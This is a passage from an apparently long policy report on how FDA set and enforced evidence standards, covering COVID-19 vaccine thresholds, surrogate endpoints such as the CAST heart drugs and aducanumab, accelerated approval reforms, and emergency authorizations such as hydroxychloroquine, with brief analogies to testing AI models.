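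Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, raised a more serious objection, telling FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn that the agency was changing the rules for companies in the middle of their trials. If true, that would have been a fair complaint, for the same reasons that pre-specification is valuable. But Hahn later testified that FDA had informally told the makers about the two-month rule while they were designing the trials. Nobody had seen efficacy results, and the rule did not change what counted as success.

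Hahn's testimony appears in a 2022 staff report by the Democratic-controlled House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. The report is openly hostile to the Trump administration, but its account of the delay matches newspaper reports from the time. Hahn said that officials pressed him to change the text and that he refused, partly because "any changes would be obviously reported" and would reduce confidence in vaccines.

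On October 6, FDA bypassed the White House by publishing its advice to vaccine makers, without asking for clearance, in an appendix to a briefing document for its advisers. Hours later, the White House cleared the full guidance, *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020). Trump called it "just another political hit job". The drug industry's main trade group supported the guidance, and nine vaccine makers had pledged in September not to seek authorization until a large trial showed their vaccine was safe and effective.

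The rule was somewhat flexible. Marks said that a median of seven weeks would not be a problem, because more safety data would arrive while FDA reviewed the application (Mezher, 2020, *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House*).

### Pfizer and Moderna

Pfizer had planned its first interim analysis for when 32 participants had fallen ill. Buntz (2020) reported that the vaccine would have passed if at least 26 of the 32 had received the placebo. A split of 26 to 6 gives an estimated efficacy of 77%, with a lower bound of roughly 44%, so even a bare pass at this early stage would have met FDA's efficacy criterion. But the result would have rested on very few cases. Fortune (2020) reported that the plan was controversial among medical experts and that other makers intended to wait longer.

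Pfizer and BioNTech dropped the 32-case analysis after talking to the FDA and agreed to wait for at least 62 cases. By the time the discussions ended, there were 94 cases. An independent committee examined them on November 8, and the next day BioNTech (2020) announced an efficacy above 90%. Like the remdesivir trial's change of endpoint, this change came before anyone had seen efficacy results, and it made the first test more demanding.

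The announcement attracted suspicion because it came six days after the election. An earlier analysis might well have made headlines in October, but Pfizer still could not have filed an application then that met the two-month rule. It did not expect to have a median of two months of safety data until the third week of November, and it waited for those data before filing on November 20.

Pfizer (2020) reported 8 cases among the vaccinated and 162 on placebo in its final analysis, an efficacy of 95%. By the formula above, the lower end of the interval is about 90%. Moderna's vaccine, which used a similar technology, had 11 cases among the vaccinated and 185 on placebo, an efficacy of 94% with a lower end of about 89%. FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine on December 11 and Moderna's a week later.

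Meadows called Hahn on the day of the Pfizer authorization and demanded that FDA act as fast as possible. Hahn thought Meadows might be hinting that his job was at risk. By then the outside advisers had met, and Hahn had told Meadows the night before that FDA would authorize the vaccine. The pressure may have sped up the authorization by hours, but there is no sign that it changed the evidence FDA required.

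We don't know whether FDA would have enforced the 50% figure, because both vaccines would have passed at 80%. The two-month rule did delay Pfizer's application, by more than a week after a very strong result. That delay came during a winter wave of infections and did harm.

### CureVac

The German company CureVac came much closer to the threshold. It tested its vaccine on about 40,000 people in Europe and Latin America and in June 2021 reported a final efficacy of 48%, based on 83 cases in the vaccine group and 145 in the placebo group. The lower end of the published confidence interval was 31%, which was high enough to meet the criterion, but the efficacy estimate fell two percentage points short of the required 50%.

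The company highlighted better results among participants aged 18 to 60, for whom efficacy was 53% against any disease and 77% against moderate or severe disease. It also pointed out that its volunteers had faced many new variants, which Pfizer's and Moderna's volunteers had mostly not faced. That was a reasonable explanation for some of the gap between its results and theirs, but it did not make the vaccine more effective against the variants then circulating.

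In October 2021 CureVac withdrew its application from the European Medicines Agency and turned to a newer vaccine. Regulators never formally rejected the product, and FDA had no application to judge. The European agency still had questions about the vaccine's modest efficacy and its quality, and CureVac said a decision was unlikely before the second quarter of 2022. Europe already had plenty of better vaccines. The 50% threshold made the weak result easy to see, but competition probably contributed as much to the withdrawal. If CureVac's result had arrived first, in November 2020, FDA would have faced a much harder decision.

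### The under-fives

The FDA came under more strain over vaccines for young children. Few became seriously ill, so a trial large enough to measure efficacy precisely would have been slow. Pfizer instead compared children's antibody levels with those of people aged 16 to 25, for whom the vaccine was known to work. Fink had described this method, called immunobridging, in 2020 and said its criteria should be set in advance.

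In December 2021 Pfizer reported that two small doses had met the criterion in children aged 6 to 23 months but not in those aged 2 to 4. The company added a third dose to the trial. In February 2022, as the Omicron variant filled children's hospitals, Pfizer and BioNTech began applying for authorization of the first two doses anyway, at FDA's request. The plan was for children to start the course while the trial of the third dose continued.

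FDA scheduled a meeting of its advisers for February 15 but canceled it four days before, saying it needed data on the third dose. Those data met the antibody criterion in both age groups, and FDA authorized the three-dose course in June. Pfizer had also announced efficacy of about 80%, but the estimate was based on only ten cases, and FDA judged it too unreliable to use. FDA ultimately kept to its criterion, though it had invited an application that did not meet it.

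The 50% figure did not hold up as well. On the same day in June, FDA authorized Moderna's vaccine for young children. Its estimated efficacy was 51% in those under 2 and 37% in those aged 2 to 5. Marks had told Congress the month before that FDA would not hold back a children's vaccine just for missing 50%. In FDA's defence, the antibody comparison was the primary test in this trial, Moderna's vaccine had passed it, and Omicron had lowered the efficacy of adult vaccines too. Still, a parent who remembered the promise of June 2020 could reasonably have thought that FDA had lowered the bar.

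### What kept the bar in place

FDA's guidance was not legally binding, and the agency could have accepted a weaker standard. It didn't in 2020, largely because the standard was public and numerical. When White House officials wanted less follow-up, they had to ask for a particular number to change, and Hahn could tell them that everyone would notice. If FDA had promised only "adequate" follow-up, the officials could have argued that five weeks was adequate, and few outsiders could have said that the agency had broken its promise.

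Holding all makers to the same standard also helped. No company had to worry that a rival would be authorized with a weaker result, which may be why the industry backed a rule that delayed its own products. The makers did not all have to use the same primary endpoint, but FDA recommended a shared definition of a case, so outsiders could roughly compare an efficacy of 95% with one of 48%.

The trials counted people who got sick, so there was little room to argue about whether the result mattered. The argument over young children was harder to settle, partly because the main evidence was an antibody level and the measured efficacy of 37% was hard to reconcile with it.

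Finally, FDA set the standard, not the seller. Pfizer could choose when to look at its data, but it could not decide that 45% efficacy or one month of follow-up was enough. Frontier AI developers can make that kind of decision about their own thresholds. Independence from the seller was not sufficient, however, because in 2020 the strongest pressure on FDA came from the government it belonged to. Hahn later said Congress or the administration should seriously consider making the agency independent of the health department.

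These advantages depended on a trial being feasible. Pfizer enrolled more than 43,000 people in 2020, and the virus was so common that enough of them caught it within months. In 2025 FDA tightened its requirements for COVID-19 vaccines and asked for new large, placebo-controlled trials. Pfizer and BioNTech started one in healthy Americans aged 50 to 64 but stopped it in spring 2026 because too few people had enrolled to produce the required data, according to Cyprus Mail's *Pfizer BioNTech halt US Covid vaccine study after recruitment struggles* (2026).

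## What goes wrong when a drug is judged by a stand-in measure?

COVID-19 vaccine makers could count people who fell ill because so many were catching the virus. For many other diseases, the outcome patients care about is too rare or too slow to count this way. Suppose 2% of patients would break a hip during a trial, and a new drug halves that risk. Investigators would need about 3,100 patients in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the benefit. If they measured bone density instead, and the drug raised it by half a standard deviation (a measure of how much patients differ from one another), they would need about 85 in each group. They could also finish sooner, because bone density rises before fracture rates fall.

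Sponsors want surrogate endpoints because of savings like these. In *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, DeMets, Psaty and Fleming call the cost of measuring how patients feel, function or survive a "powerful incentive" to design smaller, shorter and cheaper trials. But the stand-in can improve while the real outcome does not, and tests of AI models carry the same risk.

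### What makes a surrogate valid

A marker can predict illness very well and still be a bad surrogate. Suppose patients with a high level of some marker have a 20% chance of dying, and patients with a low level have a 5% chance. On placebo, half the patients have a low level. On the drug, 80% do. If the drug affects survival only by lowering the marker, the death rates are:

Placebo: 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%

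Drug: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%

Now suppose the drug also damages the heart and adds 6 percentage points to every patient's risk of death. The death rate on the drug becomes 14%, which is worse than placebo. The drug still moves the marker by the same amount, and patients with low levels still do better than patients with high levels in both groups. A trial that measured only the marker would therefore give the same result for the good drug and the harmful one.

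The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first influential definition of a valid surrogate in 1989. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the statistical methods, quotes it: a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Prentice turned this into conditions that a statistician can check. The marker must predict the outcome, and a treatment that changes the marker must change the average risk. The hardest condition is that, once we know a patient's marker level, knowing which treatment the patient received must tell us nothing more about the risk:

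P(outcome | marker, treatment) = P(outcome | marker)

The heart-damaging drug breaks this rule because a patient with a low marker level has an 11% risk on the drug, compared with 5% on placebo.

Few drugs satisfy the rule completely. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), an essay from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank that wants faster drug development, calls the criteria too rigid because a drug's whole effect rarely passes through one marker. The rule is also hard to apply, because investigators can check it only in a trial that measures both the marker and the outcome, which is the kind of trial they hoped to avoid by using the marker.

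Statisticians now usually pool many randomized trials and check whether the treatments that moved the marker most also helped patients most. Blood pressure is a good surrogate for stroke by this standard. But the pooled trials cover past drugs, and a drug that works differently may not follow the pattern. How well a surrogate works can also depend on the disease. According to the Institute for Progress, progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies, predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer.

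In 1996 Thomas Fleming and David DeMets described four ways a surrogate can fail, and the National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) reprinted their diagrams. In one, the surrogate is a by-product of the disease, as fever is of infection, so lowering it leaves the cause untouched. In another, the disease does damage by several routes, and the drug blocks only the one that involves the surrogate. In a third, the drug has effects unrelated to the disease, like the heart damage in the example.

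Finally, the drug may help patients in a way the marker doesn't measure, so a good drug looks useless. This happened with interferon gamma, a treatment for an inherited immune disorder called chronic granulomatous disease. The drug cut serious infections by about two-thirds but barely changed the laboratory measure of immune function that doctors had expected it to improve.

### The heart drugs that suppressed the wrong thing

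After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Those who have them frequently are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, reasoning that this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether it did.

CAST's design favored the drugs, because it compared them with a placebo only in patients for whom they had already worked by the surrogate measure. Investigators first tried patients on encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, and then randomized those whose extra beats the drug could suppress to receive either that drug or a placebo.

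In 1989 the investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide parts of the trial early because too many patients on the drugs were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
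|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The largest increase was in deaths from irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The investigators could not say how the drugs killed people. Non-fatal complications were about equally common in both groups, so doctors would have had little warning. They would have seen a patient's extra beats disappear and, if the patient later died, would probably have blamed the heart attack.

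*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the investigators continued with moricizine and changed the entry rules to recruit patients at greater risk of serious irregular heartbeats. They stopped that trial early too, after more patients died in the first two weeks on moricizine than without it.

### Why viral load worked for HIV

The best-known success of a stand-in measure is viral load, the amount of HIV in a patient's blood. HIV causes illness by multiplying and destroying immune cells, and HIV drugs stop it from multiplying, so most of their benefit comes from lowering viral load. Investigators also checked viral load against what happened to patients. In ACTG 320, a US trial of 1,156 people published in 1997, adding the drug indinavir to two older drugs lowered viral load and cut the share of patients who developed AIDS or died from 11% to 6%. FDA came to accept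 viral load as a basis for ordinary approval, so companies could show within months that a new combination worked, without waiting for people to fall ill.

Doctors had earlier relied on a different HIV marker, the number of CD4 cells, which are the immune cells that the virus destroys. In Concorde, a British, Irish and French trial, people who started the drug zidovudine early kept higher CD4 counts than people who waited, but they did not live longer. Both markers had a plausible biological link to AIDS, and only trials that followed patients to illness or death could show which was reliable.

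### What happened after accelerated approval

FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, during the AIDS crisis. By the end of 2023, the agency's main drug centre had used it for 307 drugs, according to the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, 2025). Neither the law nor FDA defines precisely how likely a surrogate measure must be to predict benefit.

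Most studies of how these approvals turned out concern cancer drugs. They count "indications", or approved uses, because one drug may treat several cancers. *A 25-Year Experience of US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval* (2018), a review by FDA staff, covers the first 93 cancer indications. The surrogate was response rate, the share of patients whose cancer shrinks or retreats, in 87% of them, and the trial had no control group in 72%. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed 46 indications for more than five years in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024). *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers a longer period.

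| Source | Approved | Indications | Confirmed or converted to regular approval | Withdrawn | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A 25-Year Experience of US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval* | 1992 to May 2017 | 93 | 51 (55%) | 5 (5%) | 37 (40%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 2013 to 2017 | 46 | 29 (63%) | 10 (22%) | 7 (15%) |
| *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* | 1992 to 2022 | 166 | 102 (61%) | 30 (18%) | 34 (20%) |

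FDA's staff concluded from the first row that only a small portion of indications end up without a verified benefit. That conclusion was premature because 40% of the indications were still undecided. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* reports that companies withdrew another 16 during the roughly two years of greater scrutiny that followed.

FDA's standard for confirmation raises a more serious question. *Assessment of the Clinical Benefit of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2019) re-examined the same 93 indications and found that confirmatory trials had reported longer survival for 19 of them. The trials had reported an improvement in the same surrogate used for the original approval for another 19, and in a different surrogate for 20. Bishal Gyawali, an oncologist on the team, asked in GBH's *Cancer Drugs Approved Quickly Often Fail to Measure Up Later* (2019)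 how a measure too weak for full approval at the start could later prove that the drug helped.

Liu and colleagues found a similar gap. Confirmatory trials showed longer life or better quality of life for 20 of the 46 indications they studied (43%), but FDA converted 29 to regular approval, so at least nine got it without that evidence. Of all 48 conversions they counted among drugs approved from 2013 to 2023, FDA based 19 on overall survival, 21 on progression-free survival and seven on tumour response. It made the remaining conversion despite a negative trial.

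The other 57% of the drugs may still have helped patients. Patients in a control group often switch to the new drug or take other treatments when their cancer grows, which can hide a real effect on survival. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that Edward Cliff, who co-wrote the study, recommends collecting good data on quality of life for slower cancers. But after years of sales, patients and doctors still did not know whether many of these drugs helped.

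Early access also had benefits. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* estimates that about 179,000 people on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, received cancer drugs early through the pathway by the end of 2020. About 80% of them took drugs for uses that FDA later converted, and 17% took drugs for uses that companies or FDA later withdrew. The 80% is only partly reassuring, because it counts every conversion as a success, even those that rested on a second surrogate.

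*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that patients did better on most of the accelerated-approval drugs it studied than on existing treatments. Three of its four authors work for Genentech, which makes cancer drugs. The comparison was not randomized, so patients who got the new drugs may have been healthier to begin with.

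### Makena

Makena is a hormone injection that was meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. In a trial of 463 women, 36% of those on the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. Early birth was a surrogate, or stand-in, for the death or serious illness of the baby.

FDA's reviewers questioned the surrogate and the trial, and the agency initially turned the application down. Its statistician was particularly worried that there was no second trial. After a third round of review, the statistician agreed to approval on the understanding that a confirmatory trial would address most of the remaining concerns. FDA granted accelerated approval in 2011.

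By then doctors were already prescribing the hormone, and few American women wanted to risk getting a placebo. So the investigators recruited heavily in Russia and Ukraine, according to EBSCO's *Confirmatory Trial Creates Uncertainty About 17-P*. The trial, called PROLONG, compared 1,130 women on the drug with 578 on placebo. In March 2019 the drug's maker, AMAG Pharmaceuticals (2019), announced that 11.0% of women on Makena and 11.5% on placebo had given birth before 35 weeks, and the babies in the Makena group were no healthier than those in the placebo group.

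In the first trial, about 31% of women on placebo had given birth before 35 weeks, so the women in PROLONG were at much lower risk. The company could therefore argue that Makena might still help women at higher risk, and it asked for more study. A misleading surrogate only partly explains what went wrong with Makena, though the story is usually told that way. In PROLONG the drug did not improve even the surrogate, so the first trial's result had failed to repeat. FDA's statistician had seen this risk in relying on one trial.

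Removing the drug took another four years. FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal, and the agency proposed it in October 2020. The company refused and requested a hearing, which FDA did not hold until October 2022. This time the advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. FDA withdrew Makena in April 2023, 12 years after approving it, and patients or their insurers paid for it throughout that time.

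### Aducanumab and lecanemab

Biogen's drug aducanumab clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The company ran two identical trials to test whether the drug slowed mental decline. In March 2019 it stopped both after an interim analysis suggested they would fail. When the remaining data came in, one trial showed slower decline at the high dose and the other did not.

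Biogen took the conflicting results to FDA, and the two worked together to explain them. HHS OIG found records of five meetings between July 2019 and July 2020. Congressional investigators counted at least 40, according to *The High Price of Aduhelm’s Approval* (2022), the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees' report on the drug, whose brand name was Aduhelm. The investigators called the process "rife with irregularities", according to Fortune's *Alzheimer’s drug approval by FDA ‘rife with irregularities,’ Congress finds* (2022).

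In November 2020 FDA asked 11 outside advisers whether the positive trial of aducanumab was primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain. FDA also asked whether Biogen had strong evidence that the drug affected amyloid, and five voted yes and six were uncertain. FDA did not ask them to vote on accelerated approval.

In June 2021 FDA granted accelerated approval anyway, using amyloid as the surrogate. Officials pointed out that in the positive trial, clearing more amyloid went with slower decline, and that similar drugs in development showed the same pattern. But aducanumab had also cleared amyloid in the negative trial, which weakened the officials' argument. FDA's statistical reviewer objected that the trials were designed to test mental decline, and that choosing amyloid afterwards was unacceptable. Three of the advisers resigned in protest.

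Biogen set the price of aducanumab at $56,000 a year. In 2022 Medicare decided to pay for it only for patients in certain trials. In 2024 Biogen stopped selling the drug and ended its confirmatory trial, so we may never know whether it works.

Amyloid still had some value as a target. Biogen and the Japanese company Eisai developed another drug that clears it, lecanemab. In an 18-month trial of 1,795 people, patients on lecanemab declined by 0.45 points less on an 18-point scale than those on placebo, or about 27% more slowly. Some had swelling or bleeding in the brain. Doctors still disagree about whether patients would notice a benefit of that size. FDA gave lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023 and regular approval that July. In 2024 it gave regular approval to a third amyloid drug, donanemab.

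The officials who backed amyloid in 2021 were therefore partly right about the biology, but that doesn't make the decision a good one. By then, as the Institute for Progress notes, several large trials had shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow decline, and nobody had specified amyloid clearance as the basis for approval before seeing aducanumab's results. Lecanemab's makers had already reported their large trial when FDA granted accelerated approval, so patients waited only six months for the agency to confirm the benefit.

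### Honest failure and gaming

Doctors were honestly mistaken in believing that suppressing extra heartbeats would save lives, and the CAST investigators ran a trial that could expose the mistake. In other cases, people choose or keep a weak surrogate because their drug might not win or keep approval under a better test.

A sponsor has a reason to pick the marker that its drug moves most easily, even if another marker is more closely tied to patients' health. Regulators who want to approve a drug can do the same. With aducanumab, FDA turned to amyloid when the clinical results looked too weak for regular approval. It had done something similar with eteplirsen, an earlier Duchenne drug from Sarepta, the maker of Elevidys. Sarepta had wanted to rely on data about patients' mobility, but FDA's reviewers found the data unreliable, and the agency steered the company towards the protein dystrophin.

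The reviewers then concluded that eteplirsen raised dystrophin too little to be reasonably likely to help. The head of FDA's drug centre overruled them in 2016. Her reasons included the severity of the disease and the concern that, without approval, Sarepta would run out of money for research. Eight years later the confirmatory trial, originally due in 2021, had still not shown a benefit. Meanwhile FDA had approved three more Duchenne drugs with similar effects on dystrophin. One reviewer did not think the evidence for one of them clearly met the standard but felt bound by the earlier approvals, so accepting a weak surrogate once makes it hard to refuse the next time.

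A company can also benefit from a weak surrogate by delaying the confirmatory trial, because it can sell the drug in the meantime and a bad result could end those sales. In 2022 HHS OIG reported that more than a third of the drug applications with unfinished confirmatory trials had trials past their planned completion dates, four of them by more than five years. From 2018 to 2021, Medicare and Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) spent over $18 billion on drugs with late trials. Some companies had not finished a protocol or recruited any patients more than a year after approval, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA Explains When an Accelerated Approval Trial Is "Underway"*.

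A late trial doesn't prove bad faith, though. Makena's investigators struggled to recruit Americans because the drug was already available, and Friends of Cancer Research's *30 Years of Accelerated Approval* describes the same difficulty with drugs for rare diseases. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is stalling or struggling to recruit. Starting the trial before approval addresses both problems, since patients can't yet get the drug outside the trial and the company can't yet sell it.

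A company can also finish the confirmatory trial on time and still learn little if the trial measures a second surrogate or tests different patients. In the study by Liu and colleagues, 30 of the 48 converted indications differed from the original, often because the company had tested the drug at an earlier stage of treatment. Testing different patients can bring a good drug to more people, but Cliff warns that it can leave important questions unanswered, especially if the new trial fails. Doctors then do not know whether the drug works for the patients who were first allowed to take it.

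### The 2022 reform

In December 2022, Congress strengthened FDA's powers over accelerated approval through the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The law lets FDA require a confirmatory trial to be "underway prior to approval, or within a specified time period after" (quoted in FDA Law Blog's *When Is a Confirmatory Trial Underway or Conducted with Due Diligence Enough*, 2025), and set the trial's recruitment targets and completion date. Under a January 2025 draft guidance, FDA would generally count a trial as under way only if it has begun enrolling patients and has a realistic completion date.

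The evidence supports starting confirmatory trials before approval. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that trials that started before approval finished sooner. Some of that difference may be because companies can start early more easily in common cancers, where they would have recruited patients quickly anyway.

The law also replaced the slow hearing that had kept Makena on the market. FDA must now explain a proposed withdrawal, let the company appeal in writing and meet with the commissioner or a delegate, and take public comments. FDA has to consult outside advisers only if the company asks and the advisers have not already considered the issues.

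FDA first used this procedure on Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The agency had approved it in February 2021 because some patients' cancers responded to it in a trial with no control group. At the planned analysis of the confirmatory trial, Pepaxto had failed to delay the cancer's growth, and patients on it appeared to die sooner than those on an existing drug. Advisers voted 14 to 2 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks. The maker, Oncopeptides, proposed keeping the drug on the market, perhaps for fewer patients, while the company ran more studies. Peter Marks, who decided the appeal, rejected the proposal.

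The Pepaxto withdrawal took 231 days from proposal to decision. Tobolowsky and Butler (2024), in *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*, compare this with 30 months for Makena and 11 months for the breast cancer use of Avastin, which FDA withdrew in 2011. But Pepaxto was an easy test of FDA's new powers, because the advisers had already met and Oncopeptides had stopped selling the drug in the United States in 2021. The case doesn't show how fast FDA could remove a profitable drug that patients were still demanding.

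Withdrawals were getting faster before the reform could have had much effect. Liu and colleagues found that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 among cancer drugs approved between 2013 and 2017. Jenei, Hahn and colleagues (2025) report in *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval* that the median fell from 9.5 years for 1992–2013 to 3.2 for 2014–2024. These figures probably overstate the improvement, because they don't yet include, for example, a drug approved in 2020 that will take nine years to withdraw.

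The reform also leaves FDA a lot of discretion. The agency can choose whether to require a trial to be under way. Congress created a council of senior FDA officials to make decisions more consistent. HHS OIG examined 24 approvals and found that three, those of aducanumab, eteplirsen and Makena, raised concerns. It then recommended that FDA define which applications must go to the council. FDA disagreed, and in May 2026 HHS OIG closed the recommendation as unimplemented.

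Many drugs are not subject to the confirmatory-trial rules for accelerated approval. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports on a study of two decades of approvals for adult cancers. Most were regular approvals that expanded a drug's use on the basis of a surrogate. The rules do not cover those drugs, even when the surrogate is as uncertain as in an accelerated approval.

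### The case for more surrogates

Despite CAST and aducanumab, the Institute for Progress argues that regulators should use more surrogates, provided that they are better ones. An extra year of trials can cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, partly because its patent is running out. Companies therefore tend to avoid diseases in which patients live for a long time, including cancers caught early, because a trial that counts deaths would take too long.

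The essay cites a 2015 study that compared blood cancers, where FDA relied on surrogates for 92% of approvals, with solid tumours, where the figure was 53%. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money, though surrogates may not explain the whole gap because the two kinds of cancer also differ in other ways. The study also estimated that bringing a drug to market one year sooner raises research spending by 7% to 23%, a large effect even at the low end. No study of accelerated approval includes the patients who would have benefited from drugs that nobody developed.

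But companies will invest in whatever surrogate FDA accepts, so if the surrogate is misleading, the money goes into drugs that don't help. The Institute for Progress acknowledges this risk and thinks FDA is strict in the wrong place. A 2024 review it cites examined 37 surrogates used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22, nobody had published a pooled analysis linking a treatment's effect on the surrogate to its effect on patients. Only three had consistently strong support.

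New surrogates must meet a much higher standard. FDA set up a formal programme for qualifying them after a 2016 law, and it wants pooled evidence from several randomized trials. Researchers began gathering the evidence for bone density in 2013, and FDA qualified it in December 2025. It took that long even though they didn't need to run new trials, since investigators had been measuring bone density in osteoporosis studies for decades. Only four other surrogates were in the programme at the time. A marker without that history could take decades, because someone would first have to run the trials.

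Companies have little reason to pay for those trials, since their competitors could use the surrogate too. The Institute for Progress therefore wants collective investment in testing new surrogates, along with audits of old ones. That is a better response to CAST than giving up on surrogates, because CAST was an audit of a marker that doctors already trusted.

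## What did emergency authorization do to the standard of evidence?

A company needs less evidence for an emergency use authorization (EUA) than for accelerated approval, which still requires substantial evidence that the drug changes the surrogate endpoint. In 2020 FDA used the EUA law to authorize hydroxychloroquine based on laboratory work and a few small studies, and Pfizer's vaccine based on a very large randomized trial. The law allowed both decisions, so in practice FDA chose how much evidence to require.

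### What the law requires

FDA's power to issue emergency authorizations comes from section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, codified as *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*. The health secretary must first declare that circumstances justify these authorizations because of an actual or potential emergency involving a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent. The secretary made that declaration for COVID-19 drugs and vaccines on March 27, 2020.

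FDA may then authorize a product if it reaches four conclusions:

1. The agent can cause a serious or life-threatening disease.
2. Given all the available evidence, it is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective". This includes data from well-controlled trials, "if available".
3. The product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.
4. There is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

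The "may be effective" standard has no numerical threshold. *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017), FDA's guidance on the law, explains that the agency will judge each product separately. Animal studies and laboratory results can count as evidence.

FDA must also attach conditions, as far as the emergency allows. These must ensure that doctors and patients are told what is known and unknown about the product, that patients are told they can refuse it, and that side effects are monitored and reported. But FDA can decide whether to require anyone to collect data on effectiveness. This discretion is the law's weakest point, because millions of people could take a product without anyone having to find out whether it works.

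An EUA lasts until the secretary's declaration ends or FDA revokes it. FDA must review each EUA periodically. It "may" revise or revoke one if the emergency is over, the product no longer meets the criteria, or other circumstances make that appropriate, but the law does not require it to, even if the evidence turns against the product. If an EUA lasts more than a year, FDA must explain to the sponsor in writing what is preventing approval.

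The European Union's nearest equivalent, the conditional marketing authorization, is stricter. It is a real licence, valid for one year at a time. The company must show that benefits outweigh risks and that it is likely to produce full data later, and it is legally obliged to finish specified studies. The EU never gave hydroxychloroquine a conditional authorization for COVID-19. It gave Pfizer's vaccine one ten days after FDA's EUA, so the stricter route did not have to be much slower.

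### Hydroxychloroquine

Hydroxychloroquine is an old drug for malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. On March 28, 2020, BARDA, a US government agency that develops emergency medicines, asked FDA to authorize hydroxychloroquine and the related drug chloroquine for people in hospital with COVID-19. FDA agreed the same day.

The drugs had stopped the virus in laboratory dishes. A brief report from China described improvement in 100 patients, without specifying whom they were compared with. A French team led by Didier Raoult reported that hydroxychloroquine cleared the virus from patients' noses and throats. FDA thought it reasonable to expect that patients with less virus would do better, so the case for benefit depended on viral load, a surrogate that nobody had validated for this disease.

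In *Covid-19*, a *BMJ* news report, Lenzer described the flaws in the French study. The study began with 26 treated patients and 16 controls. After six days, 70% of the treated patients tested negative, compared with 12.5% of the controls. But Raoult left out six treated patients who did not complete the six days: one died, three went into intensive care and two withdrew. Counting all six as failures would cut the success rate from 70% to 54%. The patient who died had tested negative, which shows how little the test revealed about his health. None of the controls died or needed intensive care.

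FDA had some reasonable arguments for the EUA. Doctors knew the drug's side effects well and were already prescribing it so widely for COVID-19 that supplies for people with lupus were at risk. The EUA covered only hospital patients who could not join a trial. President Trump, meanwhile, had told the public, "I think it's going to be great."

The RECOVERY trial, run by Oxford University in British hospitals, tested whether hydroxychloroquine saved lives. On June 5 its leaders stopped giving patients the drug. In the preliminary figures they sent to FDA, 25.7% of 1,542 patients on hydroxychloroquine had died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of 3,132 on usual care. FDA revoked the EUA on June 15, 79 days after issuing it.

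FDA could have caught one of the problems in March without a trial. Its pharmacologists later re-examined the papers behind the original decision and found that the papers had compared the wrong drug concentrations. At the authorized doses, the lungs would contain far too little free drug to stop the virus, and a dose high enough to stop it would be toxic.

It also learned little from the patients who took the drug under the EUA. By late May, the national stockpile had sent out about 2.4 million courses, but doctors had reported outcomes for only 1,763 patients, though the instructions required them to report. Many courses probably never reached a patient, so the gap overstates how many doctors failed to report. Even complete reports could not have shown whether the drug worked, because there was no comparison group.

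Later evidence supported the revocation. In RECOVERY's final results, summarized in *Current COVID-19 treatments*, 27.0% of patients on hydroxychloroquine died, compared with 25.0% of the others. *Efficacy and Safety of Hydroxychloroquine for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients* pooled 13 randomized trials with 18,540 patients and found that the drug had no benefit and that serious adverse events were 24% more common among patients who took it.

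### Convalescent plasma

Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from an infection. It contains their antibodies, and doctors had used it against other diseases for a century. From April 2020 the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, ran a government-funded programme that gave plasma to people in hospital with severe COVID-19 but had no control group. *Access to and safety of COVID-19 convalescent plasma in the United States* (Senefeld, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the programme was approved for 5,000 patients but enrolled 105,717, of whom about 95,000 received plasma.

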